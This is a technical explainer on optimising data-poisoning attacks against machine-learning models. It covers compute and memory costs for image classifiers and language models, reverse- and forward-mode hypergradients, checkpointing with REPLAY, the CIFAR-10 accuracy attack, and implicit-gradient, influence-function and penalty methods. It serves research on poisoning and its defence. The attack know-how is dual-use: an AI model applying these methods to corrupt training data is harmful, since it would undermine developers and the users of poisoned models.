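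A neural network's final parameters also depend on its random starting weights and the random order of the data, both set by a number called the seed. An attacker who wants poison that works for more than one seed has to average over several. With 100 outer steps and 5 seeds, the attack requires 500 training runs. If a small image classifier trains in ten minutes, the attack takes about three and a half days.

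For language models, a simple rule gives the cost of one run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to run the model forward on one token, which is a word or part of a word. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, so training needs six operations per parameter per token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same rule. A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens therefore needs

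6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

One training run would take 235 days on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A thousand such machines would need about four months for 500 runs. The largest model that Souly, Rando and colleagues trained on poisoned text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) was this size. They did not optimise their poison, so they had no outer loop to run.

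Poisoning the fine-tuning stage takes much less compute, because each training run is short. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) puts the compute needed to optimise the choice of poisoned examples against a language model at about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

### Memory and the number of poisoned values

An attacker can compute a hypergradient by working backwards through the training steps or by applying the implicit formula to the final parameters. Naive versions of both methods need far more memory than a graphics processor has.

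Working backwards through training requires the parameters from every step. A network with 11 million parameters, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, takes up 44 MB, so storing its weights for 10,000 steps takes 440 GB. The training algorithm Adam also keeps two running averages per parameter, which triples the total to 1.3 TB. General-purpose differentiation software also stores the intermediate results inside each step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes even for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

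The implicit formula needs no record of training, but it contains the inverse of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For the same network, the Hessian has 1.21 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about 480 TB. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the memory needed grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the time for the inversion grows with the cube.

| Model | Parameters | One copy of the parameters | Copies from 10,000 steps | Full Hessian |
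|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spam filter | 57 | 228 bytes | 2.3 MB | 13 KB |
| Small digit classifier | 450,000 | 1.8 MB | 18 GB | 810 GB |
| Image classifier | 11 million | 44 MB | 440 GB | 480 TB |
| Language model | 13 billion | 52 GB | 520 TB | 680 million TB |

The memory and running time can also grow with the number of poison variables. In one test by Engstrom and colleagues, the attacker's variables are the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072,000 numbers. How much this matters depends on the direction of differentiation, and Mehra and Hamm compare the main options. Forward differentiation carries the whole matrix dθ/dp through training. Here that matrix would take up 135 TB, and the running time would also grow with the number of poison variables. Backward differentiation adds only one number per poison variable, or 12 MB in total. This makes it the obvious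 choice for poisoning, but unlike forward differentiation, it needs the 440 GB record of training.

### One poison point at a time

Many early attacks optimised their poison points separately. Muñoz-González and colleagues adjusted one point until the validation loss stopped rising, keeping the others fixed, then moved on to the next. They made two passes over ten points when attacking a digit classifier with more than 450,000 parameters. Jagielski and colleagues describe a version that moves each point once per round. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of anomaly detectors that keep learning from new data, the attacker starts with no poison and solves a new bilevel problem for each point added.

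Optimising the poison points one at a time multiplies the number of training runs by the number of points. With 1,000 points and 100 steps for each, one pass takes 100,000 runs per seed. If the attacker moves all the points together, 100 runs are enough, because a single hypergradient covers every point.

Goldblum and colleagues attribute the one-at-a-time approach to the memory needed to differentiate through training. By Mehra and Hamm's count, this explanation is strong for forward differentiation, where each extra CIFAR-10 image adds about 135 GB for the 11-million-parameter network. It is weaker for backward differentiation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues used, because each extra image adds only about 12 KB.

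Points optimised separately may also work against each other. In the toy example from the first section, the model is the average of the data, the clean data are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the attacker wants the average far from 2. Suppose the attacker may add two points between 0 and 10. Optimised alone, a point that starts at 1 moves down to 0, and a point that starts at 5 moves up to 10. With both added, the average is 18/6 = 3, so F = 1, which is less than the 2.56 from a single point at 10.

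If both points move together from the same starting values, the average begins at 14/6, slightly above 2, so both rise to 10 and F reaches 7.11. A second pass over the separate points would also bring F to 7.11, because with one point at 10, raising the other now increases F, but every extra pass requires more training runs.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) compared their attack with the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which makes poisoned points one by one. They used the full MNIST training set and a 3% poisoning budget. Their attack trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones. The outer variables are that network's weights, so each update changes all the poisoned images together, and the running time does not grow with the budget.

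| Victim model | Back-gradient attack: time | Accuracy lost (points) | Joint attack: time | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 hours | 2.53 | 1.1 hours | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network | 239 hours | 0.37 | 15 hours | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | 2,153 hours | 0.09 | 75 hours | 1.11 |

Joint optimisation probably does not explain the whole gap, since the two attacks also compute their hypergradients differently. A third attack in the comparison adds points one by one without needing a hypergradient. It took only 63 hours on the convolutional network, but it failed, leaving the network slightly more accurate than before.

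Small experiments can understate how much computation it takes to optimise poison points one at a time. At a 3% budget, a training set of 1,000 images needs 30 poison points, while the 42,000 images that Lu and colleagues trained on need 1,260.

### Many trained models for the same poison

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in infinitely many ways, so θ∗(p) no longer denotes a single model. For example, suppose a model predicts ax + by from two features x and y, and trains without a penalty on only the poison point (1, p), with response 1. Any a and b with a + pb = 1 fit this point perfectly. The attacker wants the output 1 on the input (0, 1), which requires b = 1, and so minimises F = (b − 1)².

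At p = 1, gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = ½, where F = 0.25. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 1, the model already fits the data, so the weights don't change and F = 0. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0 gives F = 1. All three runs have the same poison and the same final training loss, so the differences in F come only from the starting weights.

Classical bilevel theory settles such ties either with the optimistic convention mentioned earlier or with its pessimistic counterpart. Write S(p) for the set of all θ that minimise L(p, θ). For an attacker who maximises F, the two readings are:

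- optimistic: maximise over p the largest value of F(p, θ) for θ in S(p);
- pessimistic: maximise over p the smallest value of F(p, θ) for θ in S(p).

In the small example, where the attacker minimises F, the optimistic value at p = 1 is 0. If a and b must lie between 0 and 1, the pessimistic value is 1. Training from zero gives neither of these values.

Under the optimistic reading, which gives the victim's worst case, the damage may be high whatever the attacker does, because a large network can fit its training data and still be wrong about almost everything else, even without poison. The pessimistic reading gives the damage the attacker is guaranteed whichever minimiser training finds. For a flexible network this may be close to nothing, because some minimiser probably fits the poisoned points and is unaffected by them everywhere else. Vicol and colleagues argue that neither reading describes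 the solutions that the most common algorithms find. One exception is Mehra and Hamm's penalty method, which tends towards the optimistic solution.

The implicit formula also fails. At p = 1 all four entries of the example's Hessian are 2, so it is singular (it has no inverse). Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged, so the optimality condition determines only the sum of the two derivatives, da/dp + db/dp = −½, and not their individual values.

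Vicol and colleagues take the solution with the smallest entries as the standard choice. Here, each entry is −¼. The resulting hypergradient is ¼, so the attacker would lower p. But training from zero gives b = p/(1 + p²), which is highest at p = 1. Lowering p from 1 to 0.5 reduces b from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises F from 0.25 to 0.36, which makes the attack worse.

The training procedure therefore has to become part of the inner problem. If θ_T(p, s) denotes the parameters after T steps of a particular optimiser with seed s, the attacker maximises the average of F(p, θ_T(p, s)) over seeds. Fixing the seed holds the starting weights and data order constant, so each p again leads to one model. Even then, the hypergradient may not help the attacker. Engstrom and colleagues found that hypergradients through standard training are often infinite or of little use.

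Kaplan and colleagues found that the most efficient way to train a language model is to stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. The gradient at the final parameters is then not zero, so the equation behind the implicit formula does not hold.

### Which costs better algorithms can remove

Most of the memory use is avoidable. Engstrom and colleagues save a few training states and recompute the others when needed. For 10,000 steps, one setting of their method keeps about 40 states, which takes 1.8 GB instead of 440 GB but requires about five times the computation of a single training run.

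The full Hessian is unnecessary too, because an attacker can multiply it by a vector without storing it, using roughly as much computation as two gradients. Two of the methods that Mehra and Hamm compare use memory proportional to the combined number of poison variables and parameters, about 56 MB in the example above. The attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* avoids second derivatives in its bilevel stage, which takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor. However, the test models remain small. In 2026, Liao and colleagues tested their hypergradients for poisoning on simple MNIST classifiers and, for CIFAR-10, a network with two convolutional layers.

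Training itself is harder to avoid. A warm start saves time by continuing from the current parameters after each change in the poison. Lu and colleagues varied how many steps the victim's model took between updates of the attack. The attack reduced their three-layer network's accuracy by 0.02 points with no steps, 1.01 points with one step and 1.50 points with twenty. So the training between updates can be short, but an attack that skips it hardly works.

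Vicol and colleagues found that warm-started parameters can retain a surprising amount of information from earlier versions of the outer variables, here the poison. A real victim trains only on the final poison, so an attack may look stronger during optimisation than it is. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the damage on models trained from scratch.

The attacker also remains uncertain about the victim's model and training. Averaging over more seeds reduces the random error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many runs, or 2,000 instead of 500. Extra seeds do not correct for a wrong guess about the architecture or training procedure.

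## Differentiating through a whole training run

If the attacker fixes the random seed and the number of training steps, each choice of poison leads to one trained model. The hypergradient then exists as long as every training step is smooth, even if training has not converged. The attacker can compute it by applying the chain rule one step at a time.

### Reverse mode and forward mode

With learning rate η, step t of gradient descent takes the parameters from θ_{t−1} to

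θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(p, θ_{t−1}).

The result depends on the earlier parameters and on the poison, so each step has two derivatives:

A_t = I − ηH_t and B_t = −ηM_t.

Here I is the identity matrix, and H_t and M_t are the Hessian and the mixed second derivative from the implicit formula, evaluated at θ_{t−1} instead of at the end of training. A_t describes how a small change in θ_{t−1} affects θ_t, and B_t describes the direct influence of the poison on step t.

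Reverse mode starts with an ordinary training run that keeps every state, meaning the parameters and anything else the optimiser remembers. The attacker then computes a_T, the gradient of the score F with respect to the final parameters. Multiplying a_T by B_T gives the part of the hypergradient that comes from the poison's influence on the last step. Multiplying a_T by A_T gives a_{T−1}, the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters one step earlier. The attacker repeats both multiplications back to the first step and adds up the contributions:

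hypergradient = a_T B_T + a_{T−1} B_{T−1} + … + a_1 B_1.

The toy model from the first section, whose single parameter is the average of 1, 2, 2, 3 and p, shows the arithmetic. If the loss is half the average squared distance to the data, its gradient is θ − (8 + p)/5, and a learning rate of 0.5 gives

θ_t = 0.5 θ_{t−1} + 0.1 (8 + p).

So A is 0.5 and B is 0.1 at every step. With p = 4 and a start at 0, three steps take θ to 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.1. The attacker's score is (θ − 2)², whose derivative at 2.1 is 0.2. Going backwards, a is 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. Multiplying each by B gives contributions of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, which add up to 0.035, the derivative of the score with respect to p.

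The hypergradient is 0.16 after full training and already 0.159 after ten steps. After two steps it is −0.06, because the parameter is still below 2 and raising it brings it closer to the validation value. An attacker who assumes the wrong length of training can therefore move the poison in the wrong direction.

Forward mode computes the same sum from the other end. It carries the derivative of the parameters with respect to the poison, Z_t, along with training:

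Z_t = A_t Z_{t−1} + B_t, starting from Z_0 = 0.

In the toy example Z is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and 0.175 × 0.2 is again 0.035. There is no need to store a record of training, because each Z replaces the one before. But Z has a column for every number in the poison, and each column takes about as much work as a training run. For a network that trains in one minute, computing the columns for the 3,072,000 pixel values of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take nearly six years, while reverse mode would take a few minutes.

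Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compare the two modes for tuning. Forward mode suits a handful of settings such as the learning rate, and because it produces a hypergradient after every step, a developer can adjust these settings during training. They used reverse mode for training data. They corrupted the labels of half of 5,000 handwritten digits, gave each image its own weight in the training loss, and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on clean validation images, with a cap on the total weight. This procedure identified the corrupted images. The 2026 attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* still uses reverse mode, and changes both the features and the responses of its poison points.

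### Running training backwards

In a neural network, A_t and B_t change from step to step, so the backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing them all takes 440 GB for a network with 11 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided most of this storage by starting from the final parameters and running training backwards.

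Their method relies on momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. The optimiser keeps a velocity v, which is a running average of past gradients, and moves the parameters along it:

v_t = γ v_{t−1} − (1 − γ)∇L(θ_{t−1}), θ_t = θ_{t−1} + η v_t.

The decay γ is a number such as 0.9. The program can undo a step if it has θ_t and v_t. It subtracts ηv_t from θ_t to get θ_{t−1}. It then computes the gradient at θ_{t−1}, multiplies it by 1 − γ, adds the result to v_t, and divides the sum by γ to get v_{t−1}. Plain gradient descent can't be reversed this way, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are unknown.

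The reversal is perfect with exact arithmetic, but on a computer it "fails utterly", as Maclaurin and colleagues put it. Each multiplication by 0.9 rounds off the last digits of the velocity, and each division by 0.9 on the way back enlarges the error. A rounding error grows by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps and about 6 × 10^45 over 1,000 steps.

More precise arithmetic only postpones the failure, because training works by bringing many different starting points to nearly the same end. In the toy example, runs that start at 0 and at 1 differ by less than 10⁻¹⁸ after 60 steps. Standard 64-bit numbers can't represent a difference that small near 2.4, so the starting point can't be recovered from the final value.

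Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save only the digits that rounding would destroy. They store the velocity as whole numbers and write the decay as a fraction such as 9/10. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder, which the program keeps in a buffer, and multiplying by 9 leaves room to pack some of the buffer back into the velocity. At a decay of 0.9, this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step instead of 32. That is about 200 times less storage, so the 440 GB record would shrink to roughly 2 GB.

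They used the method to tune 800 learning rates for a small network, one for each part of the network at each of 100 training steps. They also treated training data as hyperparameters. Starting from ten blank images with fixed labels from 0 to 9, they used hypergradients to adjust every pixel so that a classifier trained on the images would perform better on 10,000 validation digits. This was two years before anyone used the technique for poisoning.

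However, Engstrom and colleagues point out that this saving requires a reversible optimiser and parameters in a fixed-precision format, which current large-scale training does not support.

### Back-gradient poisoning

Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the idea to poisoning in 2017. Their attack follows the same loop as the earlier gradient attacks, but computes the hypergradient by training the victim's model for T steps of plain gradient descent and then running those steps backwards. They kept T small, from 60 for handwritten digits to 200 for a small neural network, arguing that incomplete training gives an accurate enough hypergradient.

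They reverse each step using the gradient at the later parameters, because the gradient at the earlier ones is unknown. In the toy example, stepping back from 2.1 then gives 1.95 instead of 1.8. This error does no harm in the example, because A and B are the same everywhere, but in a neural network it makes the hypergradient approximate. The error shrinks quickly as the learning rate decreases. Muñoz-González and colleagues count gradient descent with a fixed step size among the methods that can be traced backwards, while Engstrom and colleagues list it among those that cannot.

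The experiments were small. Those on spam used 100 training emails, and those on digits used 1,000 images.

| Victim model | Task | Poison points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear classifiers | Spam | Up to 20 | Error of up to 30% when 15% of the data is poison |
| Network with 10 hidden units | Spam | Up to 20 | Error of up to 25% |
| Logistic regression | All ten digits | Up to 60 | Error almost doubled |
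| Logistic regression | Making 8s look like 3s | Up to 40 | Error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50% |
| Logistic regression | Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 10 | Error rose from 2% to 4.3% |
| Convolutional network | Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 10 | Slight rise, not significant |

On a second security task, telling ransomware from harmless programs, the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. Random wrong labels did no better against the convolutional network, the only deep model in the study.

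Poison also transferred unevenly between models. Points computed on one linear classifier did similar damage to the other linear classifier and noticeable but smaller damage to the small network. Points computed on that network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Digits optimised against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

This is weak evidence that deep networks are robust, because ten points are less than 1% of the data and the attack optimised them one at a time. The poisoned digits for the convolutional network also looked the same as the images they started from, whereas those for logistic regression had visibly changed. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function explains this. An equally possible explanation is that the optimisation made little progress, in which case the test tells us little about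 what better poison would do.

They give no running times and say only that the time to compute one hypergradient grows in proportion to T. Lu and colleagues later measured long running times for the attack, which may explain why nobody had scaled it up.

### Recomputing states instead of storing them

REPLAY, a 2025 algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few training states and recomputes the others. It makes training deterministic by fixing the data order, the random changes to images and every other source of randomness, so that rerunning training from a saved state reproduces the later states.

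The simplest version saves every other state and recomputes the ones in between, which halves the storage but adds half a training run of computation. REPLAY applies the idea at several levels. It divides training into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment into k parts in the same way, and continues until it holds k consecutive states. After passing the gradient back through these, it deletes them and recomputes the states just before them. The saved states form a k-ary tree, meaning that every branching point has k branches.

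Suppose training takes T = 1,024 steps and k is 32. The first pass saves states 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 992. The algorithm then restarts training from state 992, stores the next 32 states, passes the gradient back through them and deletes them. It does the same from state 960, and so on down to state 0. It never holds more than 64 states at once, 32 from the first pass and 32 from the segment it is working on.

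In general, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. Here that means three runs: one to train the model, one to save the state at the start of each segment, and one to fill in the states within the segments, one segment at a time. A program could merge the first two. The table lists the options for 1,024 steps and the memory each needs for a network of 11 million parameters, at 44 MB per state.

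| k | Levels | States stored | Training runs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 0.9 GB |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6 | 0.9 GB |
| 32 | 2 | 64 | 3 | 2.8 GB |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2 | 45 GB |

The count of runs leaves out the backward pass through the training run. Each training step already includes a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss, so differentiating the step requires a backward pass over that backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations. This second pass also needs higher numerical precision than much of modern training uses, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training does not yet support it.

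Even so, REPLAY works on far larger models than earlier methods do. Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, from a pool of about 270,000 examples. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5% after fine-tuning on the chosen data and 41.2% after fine-tuning on the whole pool.

This calculation was less demanding than the size of the model suggests. It measured how the final loss would change if an example had slightly more weight at one step, 150 steps before the end, so the gradient had to be backpropagated through only those 150 steps. Fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added parameters. Poisoned images, by contrast, appear in every pass through the data, so their hypergradient has to cover the whole run.

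### Exact gradients that do not help

REPLAY solves the memory problem, but it does not fix the infinite or unhelpful hypergradients that Engstrom and colleagues found with standard training. The reverse-mode formula shows how infinite values can arise, because the contribution of an early step contains the product of all the later matrices A_t. In the toy example each factor is 0.5, so the influence of early steps fades. But a neural network's loss curves downwards in some directions, and there the factor exceeds 1. If each step enlarged a small difference by 10%, after 931 steps the product would exceed the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, and the computer would record it as infinity.

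Infinite values can also arise within a single step. The optimiser Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the square root has an infinite slope at zero. Engstrom and colleagues add a small constant under the root to prevent this.

Large but finite hypergradients are harder to repair, because they may be correct. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an experiment with 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with all randomness held constant. The network's parameters often took very different paths through training. The final loss varied smoothly with the optimiser's settings after a few steps of training, but became more jagged as the number of steps grew. Maclaurin and colleagues had met the same problem after 50 steps at high learning rates, and dealt with it by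 starting from small rates and stopping when the hypergradient began to grow.

Metz (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, describes such gradients as formally correct but possibly useless for optimisation. A one-dimensional example makes the difference plain. Suppose the attacker's score is

F(p) = p + 0.01 sin(1000p)

for p between 0 and 10. The score rises steadily from 0 to about 10, with a ripple so small that a graph would barely show it. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000p), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47% of all points. Nearly half the time the exact gradient tells the attacker to lower p, and small steps end at the top of the nearest ripple.

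Engstrom and colleagues change the training procedure until the ripples mostly disappear. They call a procedure metasmooth if its result changes steadily as the training data changes, and they measure this with three training runs that share the same seed. The first uses the original data, the second adds a small random change to the data, and the third adds twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1. The score is the average over all parameters, weighted by how far each one moved between the first run and the third.

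Suppose a network has two parameters. Across three runs, one goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5, and the other from 2.0 to 2.3 to 2.1. The first keeps its direction and has a net change of 0.5, while the second reverses and has a net change of 0.1, so the score is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 0.67. A perfectly steady procedure scores 1. If the runs ended at unrelated values, the score would average zero, because reversals would be twice as common as agreements but have half the weight on average. The test needs no hypergradient, so it can compare procedures with little computation before one is calculated.

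For a small image classifier, ResNet-9, the score improved when the researchers made these changes:

- They widened the network.
- They moved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, so that it came before each nonlinear function instead of after it.
- They scaled down the network's final outputs.

For the poisoning attack they also replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. A tiny change in an image can switch which value is largest, while an average changes gradually. The smoothest procedures were slightly less accurate than the best ones, but following the hypergradient raised their validation loss the most. That result is better evidence for the measure than its definition alone.

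### The attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues then ran an indiscriminate attack on a deep network. They split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and let the attacker change 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%. The poison started as the clean images. In each outer step, they trained a new network on the current poison, used REPLAY to compute the hypergradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, and moved every pixel value in the poison by a fixed amount in the direction of the hypergradient's sign, ignoring its size. Each step also used new starting weights and a new data order, so the attack averaged over seeds across its steps and did not need several runs per step.

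Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, a drop more than five times the share of the data that was poisoned. Earlier attacks on deep networks had struggled to reduce accuracy by more than the share of data they poisoned. Five years after MetaPoison's targeted attacks on deep networks, poisoning a small share of the data could also seriously reduce overall accuracy, though the classifier was still far from useless.

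The attack optimised the labels as well as the pixels, which gave the attacker more freedom than in many of the earlier attacks. Each label could be any division of probability among the ten classes, so a poisoned image might be labelled partly ship and partly frog. This is therefore not a clean-label attack, and someone who looked through the data could notice the odd labels. The experiment does not separate the damage done by the labels from the damage done by the pixels.

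For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Cancelling, until then the strongest attack of this kind, which first picks a bad model and then looks for poison that makes training stop at that model. It lowered accuracy by less than one point. The paper that introduced the attack had reported a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every pixel value lie between 0 and 1, as in a real image. Without that limit, poisoned images can contain extreme values, and a few such images can change a model much more than ordinary ones can.

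The limit is sensible because poison delivered as image files has to obey it. But the comparison shows only that the hypergradient attack is much stronger on valid images. It doesn't show which attack would be stronger if the poison could take any value, as it might when the attacker supplies features directly.

A more serious objection is that the attacker had also chosen the victim's training procedure, by making it metasmooth. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary version of the network on the same poison, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. About three quarters of the damage carried over to a procedure the attacker had not differentiated through. This suggests that an attacker can compute poison on a smooth surrogate and use it on a victim whose own hypergradients would be useless.

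### When the hypergradient is worth computing

Engstrom and colleagues also tried their method on a problem with few outer variables, the learning-rate schedule of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They represented the schedule by its values at evenly spaced points in training and started from a constant rate. After 50 hypergradient steps, the schedule matched but did not clearly improve on the best one from a grid search over more than 1,000 settings.

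If each hypergradient takes as much compute as five training runs, 50 steps take as much as 250 runs, which is a quarter of the compute for a grid of 1,000 settings rather than a twentieth. The steps must also run one after another, since each starts from the schedule that the previous one produced. With 1,000 machines, the grid search could finish in the time of a single run, while the hypergradient method would take 250 times as long. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method for settings that are few and already well tuned.

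An attacker can't optimise poison by grid search, because no number of machines could search over millions of pixel values. Hypergradients make the search possible, but the attacker still has to wait for the equivalent of several complete training runs before every step.

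## Implicit gradients and penalty methods

Even with checkpointing, an exact hypergradient takes as much computation as several training runs. The implicit formula needs only the trained parameters:

hypergradient = ∂F/∂p − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

To compute the implicit gradient, the attacker solves the linear system H v = ∂F/∂θ, where F is the attacker's objective and H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the model parameters θ. For large models, implicit methods approximate v. Penalty methods avoid the linear system by optimising the poison and the parameters together.

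### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The product of the Hessian and a vector u is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters θ move in the direction u. An attacker could estimate it by computing the gradient at θ and at θ + ru, for a small r, and dividing the difference by r. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product for about as much work, and neither method requires storing the Hessian.

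The conjugate gradient method uses these products to solve the linear system. It minimises ½vᵀHv − bᵀv, where b is ∂F/∂θ, because the gradient of this expression, Hv − b, is zero at the solution. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product and moves in a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, the method would finish in at most as many iterations as there are parameters, but attackers usually stop after a handful. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction, since otherwise the expression has no minimum.

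Another option is the Neumann series, which writes the inverse as a sum:

H⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

The sum converges if η is small enough and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Each additional term takes one more Hessian-vector product. In 2020 Jonathan Lorraine, Paul Vicol and David Duvenaud used the first terms of the sum to tune millions of hyperparameters.

The matrix I − ηH also appears in reverse-mode differentiation, where it carries the gradient back through one training step. Summing K terms of the series is therefore equivalent to going back through K training steps all taken at the trained parameters, so the attacker needs no record of training. In the toy example where the model is the average of 1, 2, 2, 3 and p, with p = 4 and a learning rate of 0.5, the terms are 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and so on. The first three sum to 0.14, and the full series sums to the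 exact hypergradient, 0.16.

The series converges slowly when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and b is 1 in both. The exact v is then 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second. With η = 1, ten terms give 1 and 9.6, and it takes 459 terms to get within 1% of the exact answer. Conjugate gradient would need only two iterations here because there are two distinct curvatures, but a neural network has a great many. The crudest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix, which gives 1 and 1. Liao and colleagues point out that this is essentially the same as differentiating through a single training step.

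They propose using KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. KFAC treats each layer separately and computes two small matrices for it: A, from the products of the layer's inputs with each other, and B, from the products of the gradients at its outputs. KFAC approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of B and A, a large matrix that contains every product of an entry of B with an entry of A. The inverse of this matrix is the Kronecker product of B⁻¹ and A⁻¹. If V is the part of b that belongs to this layer, arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the corresponding part of v is B⁻¹VA⁻¹.

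A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian would take up 4 TB. A and B together take up 8 MB. The saving introduces several errors:

- KFAC ignores interactions between layers.
- It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian without the part that can make the curvature negative.
- It replaces an average of products with a product of averages. If two examples have squared inputs of 1 and 3 and squared gradients of 3 and 1, the average product is 3, but the product of the averages is 4.

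Liao and colleagues measured the error of each method on linear regression with 100 random training examples. They added a tiny constant to the curvature so that it always had an inverse, then compared the approximate inverses with the true one.

| Method | Work per hypergradient | Error, 10 parameters | Error, 100 parameters | Error, 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | None | 17% | 39% | 49% |
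| Neumann series, 3 terms | 3 Hessian-vector products | 11% | 25% | 80% |
| Neumann series, 50 terms | 50 products | 0.01% | 0.56% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 iterations | 3 products | 0.11% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 iterations | 10 products | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | Two small inverses per layer | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

When there were more parameters than examples, three terms of the Neumann series did worse than ignoring the curvature. KFAC's steady error is less informative, because its approximation is exact for linear regression with a squared loss. The table therefore shows how the iterative methods get worse, but not how accurate KFAC is for a deep network.

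### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularised the technique in machine learning in 2017. If z is the example and ε its extra weight, training minimises L + εℓ(z, θ), and the implicit formula with ε as the outer variable gives

dθ∗/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ∗).

Multiplying this by ∂F/∂θ gives the predicted effect on the attacker's score without retraining. Differentiating the prediction with respect to the features of z shows how to change the example to raise the score. Changing it this way is a single hypergradient step at the trained model. A full bilevel attack would retrain after the step and recompute the hypergradient.

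The estimate assumes that an example's effect grows in proportion to its weight. The earlier clean data (1, 2, 2 and 3) have an average of 2. If the attacker adds copies of the number 10, the influence function predicts that each copy raises the average by 2.

| Copies of 10 added | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 7.7 |

The last prediction is impossible, since an average can't exceed the largest number in the data. The estimate uses the curvature of the clean data throughout, but every added point increases the curvature, which makes the average harder to move.

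If there were 3% as many poison points as clean points, the estimated shift would be only 3% too large. But a model with many parameters has directions that the clean data hardly constrain, and in those directions even a small amount of poison can make the error much larger. If the clean data contribute a curvature of 0.01 in some direction and the poison adds another 0.01, the estimated shift is twice the true one.

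Deep networks add the difficulties described earlier, since training stops before it converges and the Hessian is nearly singular. Researchers make the Hessian invertible by damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. A damping of 0.01 halves the estimated shift in any direction where the curvature is also 0.01. Retraining may also lead to a different minimum, which derivatives at the old one cannot predict.

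A bilevel attack needs a new approximation of the inverse Hessian after every outer step, whereas an influence function needs the inverse Hessian at only one model. Liao and colleagues therefore look for an approximation that is quick to compute.

### Penalty methods

Mehra and Hamm avoid the linear system by treating the trained parameters as another unknown. For an attacker who minimises F, they replace the two-level problem with

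minimise F(p, θ) + (γ/2) ‖∇L(p, θ)‖² over both p and θ.

The second term penalises parameters at which the training gradient isn't zero. The algorithm alternates between several steps on θ and one step on p, and gradually raises γ, so that θ ends up close to a point where training would stop.

The inverse Hessian is still present in this method, although nobody computes it. When θ minimises the penalised objective for a fixed p, the derivative with respect to θ is zero:

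∂F/∂θ + γH∇L = 0, so γ∇L = −H⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

The derivative with respect to p is ∂F/∂p + γMᵀ∇L. Substituting the value of γ∇L gives the implicit formula, evaluated at the current θ.

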